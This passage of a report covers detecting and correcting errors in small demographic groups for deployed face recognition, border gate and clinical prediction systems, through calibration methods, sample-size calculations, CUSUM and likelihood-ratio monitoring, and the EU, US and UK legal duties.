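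The largest test is by Tax and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta. Their method, MCGrad, needs a list of characteristics instead of a list of groups. It trains small decision trees on those characteristics and the model's predictions to find combinations of them for which the predictions are wrong. It repeats this until the predictions stop improving on held-out data, and leaves the model unchanged if the first round doesn't help.

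On 11 public datasets, Tax and colleagues measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group. The table gives the average reduction in that measure compared with a logistic regression.

| Method | Many automatically generated groups | Groups chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| Discretization-free method | 12% | 51% |
| 2018 algorithm | 1% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |

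MCGrad has a large advantage only for groups that nobody listed. When the groups were listed, the discretization-free method did almost as well, and MCGrad was best on only 5 of the 11 datasets.

At Meta, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models in live use. In a separate comparison, it improved overall calibration for 86% of 120 models. These results are good evidence that the method works at scale, but they measure average performance, so they don't establish that small groups benefited. Stopping training when the average no longer improves on held-out data can't guarantee that small groups benefit either.

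Some models got worse, and in a later comparison of 65 models, calibration error rose by at least 26% for the worst tenth. Tax and colleagues traced most of a sample of failures from the earlier comparison to engineers' mistakes in setting up the data, such as using training and test sets from different populations. In a long-lived system, the same mismatch can arise without any mistake, because the people a model serves next year may differ from those in the data used to correct it.

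### Testing the repair

The operator should measure the model's performance on every group before and after any of these repairs, using data that was not used to make the adjustment. A threshold will meet its target exactly on the comparisons used to set it, and a group's corrected predictions will match the outcomes used to correct them, even if much of the apparent error was due to chance.

The test data should come from different people, not just different photographs or hospital visits by the same people, and preferably from a later period. The operator should include groups that the repair was not meant to affect and people with no group label. A recognition test should report the FMR and FNMR for each group, with old and new templates counted separately. A clinical test should compare predicted and observed risks at several risk levels, because errors at low and high risk can cancel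 within a group. Each figure should have a confidence interval.

In the pooled example, testing the average would show the error falling from one point to zero. Testing by group would show that the small group's error fell only from ten points to nine, and that the large group had gained an error of one point.

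## Monitoring for slow decline in small groups

Testing a repair shows how it affects each group at the time of the test. People keep changing afterwards, so an operator has to keep measuring each group's results for as long as the system is in use. The operator should also decide in advance how much worse those results may get before someone acts.

### A baseline that stays fixed

If a group's error rate rises by 2% a month, relative to the month before, it will be about 3.3 times as high after five years (1.02^60). An alarm set to go off at a 10% increase would never go off if it compared each month with the last, but would go off in the fifth month if it compared each month with the starting level.

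The month-on-month alarm would go off by chance so often that staff would soon learn to ignore it. If a group's true error rate stays at 2% and the operator checks 1,140 of its cases a month, chance alone will raise the measured rate by more than 10% in over a third of months.

Operators still need a comparison with recent data to catch sudden faults, such as a badly installed camera. The dashi software library, by Fernández-Narro and colleagues, compares patient data between every pair of time periods. A slow change then appears as a growing distance from the earliest periods, even if neighbouring periods look alike.

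Each group needs its own baseline from the system's first months of live use, because a supplier's test results come from other people and other cameras. The operator should also keep the original baseline after a software upgrade. If each of four upgrades raises a group's error rate by 20% and the operator starts a new baseline each time, the rate will roughly double, but each comparison will show only a 20% increase.

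A fixed set of stored image pairs helps the operator find out why scores have changed. If the operator runs the same pairs every month and their scores change, the software or its settings must have changed.

A gate's log should include every attempt, successful or not, with its score, the threshold, the software version, the camera and the attempt number. It should also include the traveller's date of birth and the dates of both photographs. An agency that runs searches should record the make-up of its gallery as well, and a hospital should record each prediction, the treatment that followed and the outcome.

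### How many cases a group needs

To compare two periods, the operator needs enough labelled cases, meaning cases with a known right answer. If the error rate rises from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the number needed in each period is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The last column of the table applies if the group makes up 5% of users and the operator picks users at random.

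| Rise in the group's error rate | Labelled cases per period from the group | Random users per period |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 6% | 370 | 7,500 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 | 22,800 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,820 | 76,400 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 470,000 |

A large baseline reduces the number of new cases needed to detect a change. If the operator knows the old rate of 2% precisely, about 480 new cases are enough to detect a rise to 4%.

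Monitoring a clinical model can require far more patients, because some measures count only those who fell ill. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of pneumonia cases that a model catches takes about 290 pneumonia patients per period. If 2% of patients develop pneumonia, the hospital needs 14,500 patients from the group. If the group is 5% of all patients, the hospital needs 290,000 patients in total.

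A test can show no errors even when the true error rate is substantial. If that rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 300 trials without an error rule out only rates above about 1%.

The trials also have to be independent. At the strictest threshold in the National Physical Laboratory's test of the British police software, about 590 searches for Black women who were not in the gallery produced no false positives. If the searches were independent, the true false positive rate is probably below 0.5%. But the searches came from only 60 women, and if each woman's searches tended to succeed or fail together, that upper limit could be as high as 5%.

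### Oversampling small groups

With random sampling, most of the labelling effort goes to the largest group. Suppose an agency can check 2,280 attempts per period, 5% of all attempts come from a small group, and every group's true error rate is 2%.

| | Random sample | Equal numbers from the small group and everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cases from the small group | 114 | 1,140 |
| Standard error of the small group's rate | 1.3 points | 0.4 points |
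| Standard error of the overall rate | 0.29 points | 0.39 points |

Oversampling makes the small group's rate about three times as precise and the overall rate only slightly less precise. To calculate the overall rate, the agency has to weight each group by its share of the population. If the small group's rate is 6% and everyone else's is 2%, a plain average of the equal samples gives 4%, but the overall rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 6%, or 2.2%.

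Repeated attempts by the same people provide less information than the same number of attempts by different people. With *m* attempts per person and a correlation of *ρ* between one person's results, *n* attempts in total are worth about *n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. If 114 people make ten attempts each and *ρ* is 0.2, their 1,140 attempts are worth about 410 independent ones.

### A panel of people retested over years

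An agency can also recruit a panel of people and test them every year against their original templates. This compares each person's scores with their own earlier scores, so stable differences between people cancel out. In the Potsdam study of children's irises, such differences accounted for about 65% of the variation in scores.

Suppose the same is true of a border scheme whose scores are normally distributed, with the threshold three standard deviations below the average. If the average score fell by 0.2 standard deviations, the false non-match rate (FNMR) would rise from 0.13% to 0.26%. The agency would need about 21,000 attempts per period to detect that rise by counting rejections. It could detect the fall in scores with about 390 people per period if it tested different people each time, or about 140 if it retested the same people.

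The panel figure depends on everyone's scores falling by about the same amount. If a few people's scores fall steeply and the rest stay the same, the average may hardly change, so the agency should also examine the members with the largest falls.

Panels have their own biases because members get used to the equipment, some drop out, and those who stay grow older while new travellers join the scheme. The agency should recruit new members every year and invite people who have stopped using the gates, since frequent rejection may be why they left.

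Panels are especially useful for searches, where a miss looks the same as a correct empty result. The agency can search for panel members whose old photographs are in the gallery and count how often the software fails to find them. Measuring false matches doesn't require repeat visits, because any two photographs of different people form a labelled pair. A thousand people provide 499,500 such pairs, though these are not independent.

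### Checking every month

Waiting for 1,140 cases is slow if a small group supplies only 100 a month. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection, adds up small excesses as they arrive. If *x* is the number of errors in month *t*, the chart's value is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*).

The constant *k* lies between the acceptable and unacceptable number of errors. For rates of 2% and 4%, the best value is about 2.9 errors per 100 cases, which the example rounds to 3. The alarm goes off when *S* reaches 6.

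The last column shows a sequential test, which updates the likelihood ratio of a 4% error rate to a 2% error rate after each case. An error multiplies the ratio by 0.04/0.02, or 2, and a correct result multiplies it by 0.96/0.98.

| Month | Errors in 100 cases | CUSUM | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.36 |
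| 6 | 5 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 9.2 |
| 11 | 5 | 7 | 42 |

No single month is alarming, since five or more errors occur by chance in about one month in 20 when the true rate is 2%. The CUSUM alarm goes off in month 11 because excess errors have accumulated since month 4.

If the rate stays at 2%, this chart gives a false alarm about once every 38 years on average. If the rate jumps to 4%, the alarm goes off after about six months. A slow rise is harder to catch. If the rate starts at 2% and grows by 2% of its current value each month, the alarm typically takes a little over two years, and the rate has reached about 3.4% by then.

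An ordinary test at the 5% level isn't suitable for continual checking, because an operator who ran one on new data every month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem. If the true rate is 2% or lower, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the operator looks. In the example, the ratio passes 20 in month 11, the same month as the CUSUM alarm.

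That guarantee makes the ratio slow to respond after a long good period. Five years at a 2% error rate would typically reduce it to less than one in a quadrillion, and if the rate then doubled, the ratio would take more than four years to reach 20. The CUSUM chart can't fall below zero, so it responds much faster, but it will eventually give a false alarm. The chart is usually the better choice for a system that will run for decades.

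### Statistical tests for clinical models

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal tests that have known error rates, but they do not report a trial of a complete monitoring system.

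They describe two tests of a model's performance, *M*. The first checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount since deployment (*M*₀ − *M*₁ > τ), and the second checks whether current performance is below a fixed minimum. If the tolerance is 5 points and the minimum is 80%, a group whose accuracy falls from 90% to 84% fails only the first test, and a group that has always been at 78% fails only the second, so a hospital needs both.

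The first test, as Dolin and colleagues define it, doesn't demonstrate sustained performance, although they call it particularly useful for that purpose. It assumes that performance is acceptable until the data show otherwise, so a group with very little data will nearly always pass. For example, two errors in 100 cases are compatible with any true rate from 0.2% to 7%. To demonstrate that a group is still well served, the hospital should instead assume that the group's error rate is above the limit until there is evidence that it is below.

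The tests also need outcomes, which may arrive late or never. Dolin and colleagues suggest choosing the most informative cases to label, or using stand-ins such as billing codes or readmission within 30 days instead of 90. They warn that stand-ins can become less reliable over time. A hospital should keep checking them against true outcomes in every group. Otherwise, a change in billing practice could be mistaken for a change in the model's errors.

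### Fifty groups, and groups nobody named

An agency that tests each of NIST's 50 groups at the 5% level every month can expect 2.5 false alarms a month even if nothing changes. Testing each group at the 0.1% level would keep the chance of any false alarm in a month to about 5%. But detecting a rise from 2% to 4% would then require about 2,480 cases per group in each period instead of 1,140.

Another approach is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Dolin and colleagues mention two methods for this. One of them, e-BH, can use likelihood ratios like the one in the example. With 50 groups and a 5% limit, it flags the *k* groups with the highest ratios if each ratio is at least 1,000/*k*. A group failing alone needs a ratio of 1,000, but if ten groups are failing, each needs only 100. The group in the example, with a ratio of 42, would take about four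 more months at a 4% error rate to reach 1,000.

Fifty CUSUM charts like the one above would together give a false alarm about every nine months. Most agencies could investigate alarms at that rate.

The failing group may not be on the list. With ten recorded characteristics that each have four possible values, there are 7,680 groups defined by three characteristics, and testing them all at the 5% level would produce about 384 false alarms. The analyst can instead search for a group in one half of the data and test it in the other, as Singh and colleagues do in SHIFT.

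Dolin and colleagues propose monitoring the joint distribution of patients' characteristics and the model's errors. This could detect rising errors in a small group even when the average error rate is steady. But it could also raise an alarm when more elderly patients arrive and every group's error rate stays the same, so the hospital would still have to distinguish changes in the patient mix from changes in error rates within groups.

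They acknowledge that detecting gradual decline with limited data, especially within subgroups, "remains an important open challenge". They list methods that track cumulative changes as one possible way forward. They class control charts as heuristics that lack formal guarantees, but this is too dismissive of a CUSUM chart of error counts, because an analyst can calculate its average time between false alarms. The shortage of labelled cases is the harder problem.

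### Signals that need no labels

Operators can also watch people's behaviour, which often changes before anyone has checked an outcome.

| Signal | What an increase may indicate | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retries | More false rejections | People who give up after one failure |
| Failed captures | Worn fingerprints, poor lighting or a badly placed camera | Good captures that don't match an old template |
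| Manual fallback | People whom the system repeatedly rejects | People whom staff send to the desk before they try |
| Abandonment | People leaving because of errors | People who have no alternative and must stay |

A successful retry is almost a label, because it suggests that the person who failed the first time was probably genuine. This works only if the log keeps both attempts. If a group fails 30% of attempts and each traveller gets three independent tries, only 2.7% will end up at the staffed desk, so a log of final outcomes would hide most of the failures.

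These signals also change for reasons unrelated to the model. A new sign telling people to try again will increase retries, and a long queue at the desk will reduce manual fallback. Comparing groups at the same gate and time removes some of these influences, though a sign in English may affect only people who can read it.

None of these signals reliably reveals false matches. An impostor whom the gate accepts has no reason to try again, and an innocent person who appears on a candidate list may never find out. A chatbot user who believes a wrong answer may also never learn that it was wrong. Behavioural signals can help an operator decide which cases to label first, but a month with few signals doesn't prove that the system is working.

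### The privacy cost of group data

To measure errors by group, an operator has to know who belongs to each group. Travel schemes already hold dates of birth, but recording ethnicity for every member would create a sensitive file that officials could misuse or thieves could steal. Keeping face images for years so that testers can reuse them adds to the risk, since people can't replace their faces after a leak.

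A panel needs much less data. With 140 volunteers in each of 50 groups, 7,000 people would state their origin, and the agency wouldn't need to record it for anyone else. But volunteers may differ from other users, and their tests can't show what happens to real suspects. To find out whether police question innocent Black people more often after false matches, someone has to record the ethnicity of the people the police question.

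Results for small groups can also reveal information about individuals. A monthly figure for a group of three could identify the person the system rejected. But if the agency removes every small group from its reports, it hides the groups that most need attention. A reasonable compromise is to publish figures that cover a longer period and let a few authorised analysts see the monthly ones.

Amendments to the EU AI Act now in force widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias in certain cases, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This removes one obstacle to testing, but operators still have to protect the data.

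### From alarm to action

After an alarm, the operator should first check whether the camera, the software or the staff changed when the errors began to rise, and run the fixed set of image pairs. The operator then collects new cases from the flagged group, because the ones that triggered the alarm may exaggerate the problem. If the rise is real, its cause determines whether to use a new template, new software or a new threshold.

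How much evidence to require before acting depends on the consequences of being wrong. An agency can open another staffed desk on weak evidence, since a mistake would waste only staff time. It can reasonably wait for a confirmed result before calling back a whole age group for new photographs. If a possible error could lead to an arrest, the police should suspend automatic use of the match while they investigate.

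No monthly test will have much statistical power for a group of 40 people, but the agency can still examine each failure and ask the people concerned what happened. The plan should name the person who receives each alarm and set a deadline for a decision. Otherwise, alarms may go unresolved.

### Standards and legal duties

ISO/IEC 19795-10, the international standard for measuring demographic differences in biometrics, is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. An agency could require a supplier to follow it and repeat the tests every year, which would give comparable figures over time.

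In the European Union, Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Amendments to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026 with a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert. According to the European Parliament's summary, they postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products covered by other EU safety laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists revised monitoring requirements among the changes.

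*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by another law firm, Cuatrecasas, describes the delay as applying to sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 72's monitoring duty is in a different chapter, but those sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty has little practical effect until they apply.

The Act lists remote biometric identification as high-risk but excludes one-to-one checks that only confirm a claimed identity, so an ordinary border gate may fall outside the list. Systems already on the market before the high-risk rules apply are also generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must eventually comply, but an old, unchanged model in private use could remain exempt indefinitely.

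US medical-device law has a similar gap. Since December 2022, the FDA has had explicit legal authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future changes to a device and how the manufacturer will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. This makes it easier to update a model that has drifted, but a manufacturer who plans no changes doesn't need a plan. Dolin and colleagues note, however, that FDA guidance on medical software emphasises monitoring performance in real use.

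Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, says in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (17 March 2026) that all police forces using face recognition should routinely test for bias, whether it comes from the technology's design, its training data or the make-up of a watchlist. Essex Police had already paused its live face recognition after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias.

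The call is guidance, but it has a basis in existing law. The ICO's *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) says data protection law already requires appropriate steps to identify and eliminate bias. It suggests adding specific rules on technical performance and statistical validity, and warns that regulators usually can't enforce codes of practice directly. Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the regulator's later audits of five police forces produced 107 recommendations, and that the forces accepted all of them at least in part.

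The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) says the watchdog the government has promised would be able to monitor compliance and enforce standards, but the plan is not yet law. For now, police forces have a general duty to look for bias, but the regulator's call doesn't specify how often to test, how many cases to use or how large a difference between groups is acceptable.
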